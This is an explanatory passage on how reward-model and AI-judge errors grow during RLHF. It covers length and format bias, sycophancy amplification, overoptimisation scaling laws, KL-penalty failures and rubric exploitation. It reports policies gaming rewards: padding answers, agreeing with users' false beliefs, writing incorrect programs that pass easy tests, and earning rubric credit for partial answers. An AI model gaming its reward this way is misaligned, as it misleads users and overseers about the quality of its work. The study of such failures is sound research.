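Any feature that accompanies quality in the data can become a substitute for it in the same way. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar biases towards lists, text formatting and emojis. Confidence and agreement with the user can also become substitutes, and raters may favour them for their own sake.

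### Can a reward model learn to ignore length?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists three standard corrections for length bias. A developer can divide the reward by the response's length, train the reward model to be insensitive to length, or use regression afterwards to estimate and remove the effect of length.

Dividing scores by length is flawed because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, only differences between scores have meaning, so subtracting 3 from every score doesn't change the model's predictions. Suppose a 100-word response scores 2 and a 40-word response scores 1. Dividing by length gives 0.020 and 0.025, so the shorter response wins. Subtracting 3 from both scores before dividing gives −0.010 and −0.050, so the longer response wins.

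Regression avoids this problem but can remove too much. In the example with the 60% link, longer responses score 0.47 points higher on average. The length bonus accounts for 0.41 of that, and the remaining 0.06 reflects other evidence that longer responses in this dataset tend to be better. A regression on length alone would subtract both.

Other methods change how the reward model represents a response. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, computes separate scores for quality and length, and the developer discards the length score before training the policy. To use this method, the developer has to know in advance that length is the problem.

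Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid that requirement. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response, and processes it in four steps:

1. An encoder converts the list into two parts, one meant for information that should affect the reward and the other for everything else.
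2. The reward model computes the score from the first part only.
3. A second predictor tries to guess the raters' choice from the other part, and training adjusts the encoder to make that guess fail.
4. A decoder has to reconstruct the original list from both parts, which discourages the encoder from simply throwing information away.

Training also limits how much information each part can carry. Yang and colleagues sorted solutions to mathematics problems by length and compared the average reward in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for another method set to ignore length. However, the ordinary reward models here gave shorter solutions higher rewards. The result shows that CausalRM's rewards vary less with length, but not that it would avoid the usual preference for long-winded chatbot answers.

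In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues planted a spurious feature by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses in a training set and 20% of the rejected ones. They tested the reward models on comparisons in which the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected responses. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points and CausalRM's by 1.7. The paper calls this a test of sycophantic bias, but a fixed opening phrase is much easier to isolate than agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, which varies from one conversation to another.

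CausalRM also produced better policies. On mathematics tests similar to its training data, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before RLHF.

These results are stronger than the theory behind the method. Steps 2 and 3 push any feature that helps predict raters' choices into the part that determines the reward. If length helps predict those choices, it is pushed there too, and the limit on information is the main thing that counteracts this. The labels alone cannot show whether a feature caused a rater's choice or merely accompanied it.

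Filtering can also remove information the developer needs. InfoRM, an earlier method, keeps only the information relevant to preferences, and its policy's accuracy fell to 48.0% in the same mathematics experiment. Yang and colleagues found that the policy often wrote incomplete solutions without the final answer in the required format, which plausibly explains much of the fall.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) proposes BNRM, a reward model that scores each response as a weighted sum of factors, where neither the factors' values nor their weights can be negative. Training pushes most values and weights towards zero, which is meant to eliminate factors that contribute little. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between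 reward and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for BNRM.

The gain in accuracy was much smaller. The ordinary reward model picked the better response in only 33.6% of these hard comparisons, and the paper's overall averages imply about 36% for BNRM, so both did worse than guessing. The better responses in this test are the shorter ones, so the scores of a reward model that recognised quality would tend to correlate negatively with length. Even a correlation of 0.123 is therefore in the wrong direction. The reward models were also small, with about 2 billion parameters.

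In a separate test with a larger reward model, two experts compared 50 pairs of responses, each with one response from a policy trained with BNRM and one from the same language model before that training. On average, they preferred the BNRM policy's response in 51% of pairs and the earlier model's in 31%. This suggests the training helped, but it does not show that resistance to length was the reason, because the experts did not compare the policy with one trained on an ordinary reward model.

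A more direct test keeps the content the same and varies only the length. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) did this by rewriting responses, and reports that length did not affect its reward models' scores when the content was equal. It also reports that using these models led to better and shorter responses than using an ordinary reward model.

### When correcting one bias shifts the problem

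Corrections for reward model bias do not always work on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to several reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark different from the data used to develop the correction. For one model with 8 billion parameters, the correction raised the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.369 to 0.441. It made no significant difference to the other models, which their developers had already trained to avoid length bias. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias again on the kinds of responses the policy will write.

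Successfully correcting one bias can also leave others in place or increase their effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this can happen when a reward model relies on several correlated features, each of which is partly informative about quality. If long responses also tend to sound confident, a reward model that can no longer use length may weight confidence more heavily. The policy then gains less from padding and more from sounding confident. The paper identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be involved when a developer corrects for length.

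This would be a poor trade for many developers. A user can see that an answer is too long and skip part of it, but may not notice that it is overconfident or tailored to their opinions. Developers who correct for length should therefore measure confidence and agreement with the user, as well as length, before and after the correction.

*BA-DPO* similarly notes that correcting for length alone leaves reward models' preference for certain formats intact. Its method doesn't use a separate reward model. The developer names the attribute associated with the bias, and the method adjusts the predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to the other. This lets the developer directly control which biases to remove, but it doesn't protect against biases that nobody has named.

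Choosing an attribute to correct for, such as length or format, is also a decision about what the reward function should reward. Extra length is padding in an answer about boiling an egg, but a mathematical proof may need it, and a user who asks for a list wants the formatting. A correction that treats length or format as irrelevant to every prompt would penalise some responses for doing what the user asked.

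## Why does training enlarge small errors in the reward?

Even if a reward model scores most responses sensibly, training with it can produce a policy that is worse than the starting model. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, so the most harmful errors are those that raise a response's score, even if they are small or affect responses that the starting model rarely writes.

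### How a small bonus becomes a strong preference

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty comes from balancing a gain against a cost. Suppose the policy moves a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. Per unit moved, the average reward changes by r(A) − r(B). The KL divergence changes by log(π(A)/π_start(A)) − log(π(B)/π_start(B)), and the objective charges β times that amount. At the best policy no such move helps, so the gain equals the cost:

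r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(π(A)/π_start(A)) − log(π(B)/π_start(B))]

Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives the odds:

π(A)/π(B) = π_start(A)/π_start(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

This holds for every pair of responses, so the probability of each response y is proportional to π_start(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose A and B are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward for A is 0.5 too high. With β = 1, the best policy favours A by 1.65 to 1, or about 62% of the time, which is also the share of raters' votes that a Bradley–Terry model would predict for A. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to about 148 to 1, so the policy chooses A over B more than 99% of the time.

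A real difference in quality can outweigh A's bonus of 0.5. If B's score should be 0.6 higher than A's, B still leads by 0.1 after the bonus and is favoured by 2.7 to 1 at β = 0.1. If B's score should be only 0.4 higher, A is favoured by the same odds. Strong optimisation therefore does the most damage where the real differences in quality are smaller than the errors in the reward.

Training can also make rare responses common. Suppose the starting model writes A 1,000 times less often than B, and A's reward gets a bonus of 0.5. At β = 0.1, A is still less common than B after training, with odds of about 0.15 to 1. At β = 0.05, the odds are 22 to 1 in favour of A. Raters who judged the starting model's responses might rarely have seen A.

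### A reward that is right about most responses

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, separates the reward into a true part and a spurious part:

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

Here q is the probability that the response is acceptable, s is the score for a spurious feature, and α is the weight on the true part of the reward. The best policy is proportional to π_start × exp(αq/β) × exp((1 − α)s/β). The last factor cancels if every response has the same s, but it does harm when it favours responses that are otherwise poor.

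Gans gives an example with three responses and α = 0.6:

| Response | Starting probability | Acceptability (q) | Spurious score (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the starting model's responses, this reward looks like a good guide, with a correlation of about 0.88 with acceptability. But the worst response has the highest reward. Gans shows that as β approaches zero the policy always writes C, and average acceptability falls from 74% to 40%. Applying the formula at values in between shows that quality rises before it falls:

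| β | Average reward | Acceptability | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.552 | 74% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 82% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 86% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 78% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 55% | 69% |
| Approaching 0 | 0.640 | 40% | 100% |

Early on, the policy mainly shifts probability from B to A, because A's reward is 0.14 higher than B's. C's reward is only 0.02 higher than A's, so this difference has little effect until β is very small. The average reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the policy turns from A to C.

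Gans suggests that developers whose goals may change should leave the language model unchanged and select among its responses when someone uses it. One such method is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This makes the criterion easy to replace, but it does not fix a faulty reward. In the example, choosing the best of 4 responses raises acceptability to 84%, while choosing the best of 100 lowers it to 47%, because the 100 responses usually include C.

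### How a lean towards agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues apply the same formula to sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. If M is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's responses of one kind, then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × M(agreeing) / M(correcting)

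Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when M is larger for agreeing responses. When β is large and optimisation is weak, M is larger for the kind of response with the higher average reward. When β is small, the few highest-scoring responses mostly determine M, so the kind with the lower average reward can have the larger M.

Suppose the starting model agrees half the time, and every agreeing response scores 1. One correction in ten is excellent and scores 2, while the rest score 0, so corrections average 0.2. Training with β = 1 raises agreement to 62%. Stronger training, with β = 0.2, lowers it to 6% because most responses become excellent corrections. The reverse would happen if a few agreeing responses had exceptionally high scores, so a mild training run may not show whether a stronger one will raise or lower agreement.

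Shapira and colleagues also note that training has little to amplify if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs. This protection weakens with stronger optimisation (lower β). If the model agrees 1% of the time and the reward gives agreement a bonus of 0.5, training raises the rate to 1.6% at β = 1 but to 60% at β = 0.1.

If the Bradley–Terry model is true, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided preferences, so agreeing responses can have a lower average reward even when raters choose them more often. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth loses 99% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward for agreeing responses is 0.09 lower than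 for corrections.

If the Bradley–Terry model is false, the learned reward can favour correction even when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample with two agreeing responses, A and B, and two corrections, C and D. Raters choose D over C 94% of the time, C over B 64% of the time and B over D 98% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can fit them. The raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mostly because raters so often choose B over D. But the fitted scores imply that they choose B over D only 58% of the time, and the average reward for agreeing is 0.07 lower than for correcting. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average log-odds reliably predict which side the reward favours when they favour one side by a large amount compared with the error in the fit.

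The experiments directly measured the difference in reward between responses written to support the user and responses written to be accurate. Each prompt was a factual question to which a user had added a wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user had the higher average reward.

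As predicted, increasing n in best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and decreased it on the others. A policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the model it started from. The two sets of instructions may have changed tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length, so part of the measured gap could reflect style.

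One proposed fix subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The penalty equals β × log(M(agreeing) / M(correcting)) when that is positive, and zero otherwise. If all agreeing responses have the same undeserved bonus of 0.5 and the scores otherwise match, the penalty is exactly 0.5. Training with this penalty gives the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF policy among all those no more sycophantic than the starting model. It doesn't remove the starting model's existing sycophancy.

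The correction also needs a way to detect, during training, when a response endorses a false belief. The policy might learn to agree through hints and selective emphasis that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF would produce less sycophancy if the people who write the prompts did not rate the responses.

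### When true quality starts to fall

The rise and fall in Gans's example is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

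The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the loss that later outweighs it. Under best-of-n, the score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

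Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, and training on the same data four times didn't help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion but reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The labels contained no rater error because the gold model always marked the response it scored higher as better. The fall in gold score came entirely from the small reward models' imperfect imitation of the gold model, so biased or careless raters would add to it.

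Random noise alone would not explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. If their variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. For quality to fall, the error has to be larger or more common among the responses that optimisation selects. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an imperfect reward can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement.

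The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More recent experiments show the same divergence with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions earned reward for meeting written criteria. Its gold score on a different set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while its training score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

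Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The formula fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. Increasing M from 10,000 to 100,000 raises √(log M) by only 12%, so adding more data soon helps little. With that tenfold increase, the developer can justify raising K by roughly 2.3. A developer who moves the policy further than the data supports gains nothing and risks overoptimisation.

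This law accounts for random errors in the labels, but not for raters who share a bias. With biased raters, more comparisons would let the policy move further towards the wrong target.

### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty depends on the average change over all responses, so a rare response with an enormous score can raise the average reward with little penalty. Suppose the starting model writes a certain string of text once in a billion responses, and the policy learns to write it once in a hundred. This adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly gives the string a score of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, even if the other 99% of responses don't improve.

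The reward a policy can gain from overscored responses depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-billion response scores about 6, so raising its probability to 1% adds only 0.06 to the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones become rare only slowly, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward at a tiny KL divergence while being no better than the starting model. The paper found no sign of such heavy tails in the open reward models it tested. A developer can also cap the scores, which removes this danger.

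The penalty can also fail when no scores are extreme. All the rewards in Gans's example lie between 0 and 1, and a policy that always writes C has a KL divergence of only 3.9. The penalty prevents this policy only if β is large enough, and a developer who doesn't know the size of the error can't calculate how large β must be.

Reported KL values can also mislead. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model being trained on legal questions fell from 50% to 33% accuracy on 84 test items between steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that value were measured over whole responses to the same questions, the model's accuracy could differ from the starting model's by at most about 6 percentage points. The logged value may instead be an average per token, and small differences per token can add up to a large change over a long answer. With only 84 items, some of the fall may also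 be due to chance.

### Which defences work?

Gao and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty had a similar effect to stopping early. The policy settled sooner, but its gold score at a given distance from the starting policy did not change. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed a reward model partway through training. The policy's initial response did not depend on β. Its final response levelled off at about half of what the exponential formula predicts, as if training included an extra penalty. β mainly limits where the policy ends up, while the learning rate and number of steps determine how fast an error spreads at first.

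Early stopping needs a measure of quality separate from the reward, because the reward keeps rising after quality peaks. Short trial runs are an imperfect substitute. Wang and colleagues trained eight reward models that gave more or less credit for headers, lists, closing summaries and links to further resources, and used each to train six starting policies. Before training the policies, they calculated how closely each feature varied with the change in reward among each starting policy's responses to the same prompt. They correctly predicted the direction of all 20 feature changes for which the forecasts from the six starting policies agreed, and their calculations explained 82% of the variation in the changes after 200 steps.

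A similar calculation ranked the edits by how much they would widen the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger reward models. The predicted ranking nearly matched the actual one over the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but by step 200 the actual ranking had reversed. Two of the edits, which gave more credit for summaries and less for headers, also unintentionally affected length, and 48% and 30% of responses reached the maximum. A developer who judged these edits after 30 steps would have chosen the wrong ones. The ranking held for three ordinary upgrades of the reward model, so the reversal is not inevitable. All the runs used one small language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

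Ensembles combine several reward models, for instance by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this reduced overoptimisation. Ensembles should work best when the models make different mistakes. If one reward model in five gives a response an undeserved bonus of 0.5, averaging reduces the bonus to 0.1, and at β = 0.1 the odds fall from 148:1 to 2.7:1. Taking the lowest score removes the bonus. But if all five models learned from raters who favour confident answers, all five will probably give the bonus, and neither method will help.

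Fresh ratings can correct errors that an ensemble's members share, because they add new information. In Gans's example, only about 4% of comparisons between the starting model's responses would include C. After training with β = 0.005, about 90% would, so raters would have many chances to mark it down. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that the gains shrink with successive rounds.

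This defence relies on raters recognising the fault when they see it, but Wen and colleagues' raters often missed the errors in persuasive wrong answers. The developer also has to add responses from other models or earlier versions of the policy to recover good responses that the policy has stopped writing.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy on preference comparisons helps predict how well it will work in training. In a 2025 comparison by Evan Frick and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of RLHF better than the other measures tested. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size.

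Accuracy counts every comparison equally, while the result of strong optimisation depends on which responses score highest. Gans's reward model ranks 92% of the comparisons between different responses correctly, because most of them are between A and B. Under the strongest optimisation, it still produces a policy that always writes C, with 40% acceptability. A reward model that ranked B first, A second and C last would get only 8% of the comparisons right, but its policy would always write B, with 60% acceptability. With a moderate penalty, Gans's model does better, reaching 86% acceptability at β = 0.03. Which reward model is preferable therefore depends on how strongly the developer optimises.

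Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores. Suppose one reward model ranks every pair of these responses correctly but separates their scores by 0.01, while another ranks 90% of pairs correctly and separates their scores by 1. The second gives a signal 100 times as strong, so it may produce a better policy over a limited number of steps despite its mistakes.

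Multiplying a reward model's scores by 100 would help if the gaps between them were too small everywhere, but not much if the model already scored good answers far above gibberish and only gave competent answers nearly equal scores. The gaps that matter are those between the scores of the current policy's own responses, so a reward model that trains one policy well may be a poor choice for another.

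RewardBench 2 (2025) found that reward models' scores on its benchmark tracked their results in best-of-n sampling well. In reinforcement learning, a high-scoring reward model could still train a weaker policy if it came from a different family of language models than the policy did. The paper recommends that developers reuse the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model in their own training setup instead of simply taking the top-ranked model.

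## Do AI raters and written rubrics remove these errors?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use substitutes. A language model acting as an AI judge can compare two answers using written principles, or mark one answer against a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria. For some tasks, a program can check the answer instead.

### What people still decide

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022. A language model compared pairs of responses according to written principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness, while people still rated helpfulness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards to this method, which applied one fixed set of principles to every task.

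Someone has to write the principles and decide what happens when they conflict. A principle that favours the less harmful answer doesn't specify whether refusing to discuss drug doses is itself harmful. Human raters would answer that question from their own views, whereas an AI judge's answer depends on its training. The developer who picks the judge therefore also picks an interpretation, often without knowing what it is.

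Rubrics make more of these choices visible. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version, a judge marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is:

reward = (weight of desirable items met + weight of undesirable items avoided) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for the egg question gives 5 points for the cooking time, 2 for cooling the egg, and 1 each for altitude, pan size and the egg's age. The one-line answer scores 7 out of 10 and the three-paragraph answer scores 8. If the rubric's author adds an undesirable item, "includes unnecessary detail", and gives 2 points to answers that avoid it, the short answer wins by 9 to 8 out of 12, even though the judge's marks on the original items haven't changed. A developer can have a language model write the rubrics too, but must then choose that model and its instructions.

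Verifiable rewards come from a program that compares a final answer with a known one or runs tests on code. People still supply the answers and tests, and the reward reflects only what these check. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for instance, learned to write incorrect programs that passed easy tests.

Choosing the better of two responses correctly is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than getting a mathematics problem right, because guessing rarely works in mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models criticise two responses and then choose the better one. When the models chose correctly, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guessing could produce such numbers. For example, a judge that understands 60% of comparisons and guesses on the rest gets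 80% right, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are luck. However, the researchers counted a critique as sound if it resembled a human one, so they may have marked some valid but different points as flawed.

### When AI judges agree with each other

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared human and AI labels in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper from the COMEDI workshop on disagreement in annotation. They used 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, half concerning helpfulness and half harmlessness. Thirty-three raters from a graduate computer science course scored the responses one at a time and, on another occasion, chose between the two in each pair. Two raters judged each pair.

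The raters agreed moderately in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. But the format affected their answers. A rater's scores implied the same preference as their direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a separate answer.

Dsouza and Kovatchev mainly derived labels from language models using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model, and treated the response with lower perplexity as the preferred one. Agreement between models, measured by kappa, was above 0.8 in four of the five pairs they examined and 0.75 in the fifth. The models' labels correlated only moderately with human labels. When the researchers instead asked four models to judge the responses, the labels from three models had correlations of 0.20 to 0.25 with human labels, and those from the smallest model showed no correlation.

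Three of the five pairings compared a model with its own fine-tuned version, so high agreement there is unsurprising. But agreement was also above 0.8 between base models from two different companies, Mistral and Meta. Models trained on similar text will tend to assign high probability to the same sentences, whether or not people find those sentences helpful. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and a current model would probably match human preferences better.

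Stronger judges still share mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges on a classification task, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Even when all nine agreed, up to 15% of their verdicts may have been wrong.

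Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stays at 0.21, adding more judges can never raise the total above the equivalent of 4.8 independent judges (1/0.21). The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) similarly found that mixing model families did not make errors independent.

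AI judges can also reward mistakes they share with the model being trained. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. Training a policy with such a judge would do little to correct their shared errors.

### Position, length and self-preference

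AI judges can favour a response because of its position. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often a judge's verdict changed when they swapped the order of two responses, and subtracted how often it changed when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was between 21 and 37 verdicts in 100 for two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026.

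Other tests found larger position bias in fairly recent models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On a set of comparisons with expert labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its favoured position 50.2% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5%. Flash's judgments were also highly repeatable, so repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order would not have exposed the bias.

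Position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards one position by only 4 points in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used article summaries, swapping the order of the responses affected the model's verdict on 908 comparisons. It chose the second response in 794 of these and the first in only one. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on its own task. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the scores cancels the effect but doubles the cost.

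Length bias has weakened or reversed in newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five 2026 judges penalised it, often rejecting the better answer when it was padded. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that includes older and smaller judges, still found a preference for longer responses. When human raters called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

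A judge may also favour its own work, but this bias is hard to separate from real differences in quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients, 30 times, from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, so that writing style could not reveal the source. The same models then scored all 300 selections without being told which model had made each one.

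Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average, by as much as 1.09 points on a seven-point scale. After the researchers accounted for each selection's quality and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average preference fell to 0.003 points. But labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its average score by about 0.4 points, regardless of its actual source.

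This experiment cannot show whether judges favour their own prose, because it did not show them any. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a test for this bias that uses ordinary answers. The test compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses an equally wrong answer from a similar model. Without that comparison, a judge that chooses its own wrong answer because the question is hard can look biased towards itself.

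### Policies that learn to satisfy the rubric

A judge's errors matter more in training than in a benchmark, because the policy can learn which criteria the judge marks too generously. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with a separate rubric for each prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the responses, but its scores were not used in training.

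Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share rose over training from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The most common error was to count a criterion as met when the response met only part of it. If a criterion asked for a dose and a daily limit, for example, the judge might give credit for the dose alone. Judges also inferred statements that a response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of a specific claim. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, with nearly the same proportion of each type.

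Better grading did not fix flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they compared the responses without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

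The rubrics' weights may explain this. In a sample of 500 rubrics, items that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of "contains" items that the policy satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, and lowered the share of error and unwanted-content items it satisfied from 51.6% to 49.6%. With those weights, the first change adds about 13 points to the reward and the second subtracts 0.2. An author can easily list facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and "contains" items still carried 76.1% of the weight there.

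The comparison without a rubric is also an imperfect standard, because Lukassen and colleagues' results suggest that current judges may mark down long answers for their length. The decline in factual correctness is more worrying, though human experts would need to confirm it. The researchers also trained each configuration only once.

Several proposed remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria and weights in response to the policy's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study exploitation by planting a known bias in the judge, which lets them identify when the policy starts to exploit it (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

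Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how probable those responses are under the same policy without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate when to stop training.

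### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and the reward model keeps some of the original's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten public reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

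Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". When one developer trained a reward model on each using the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models before any reward training.

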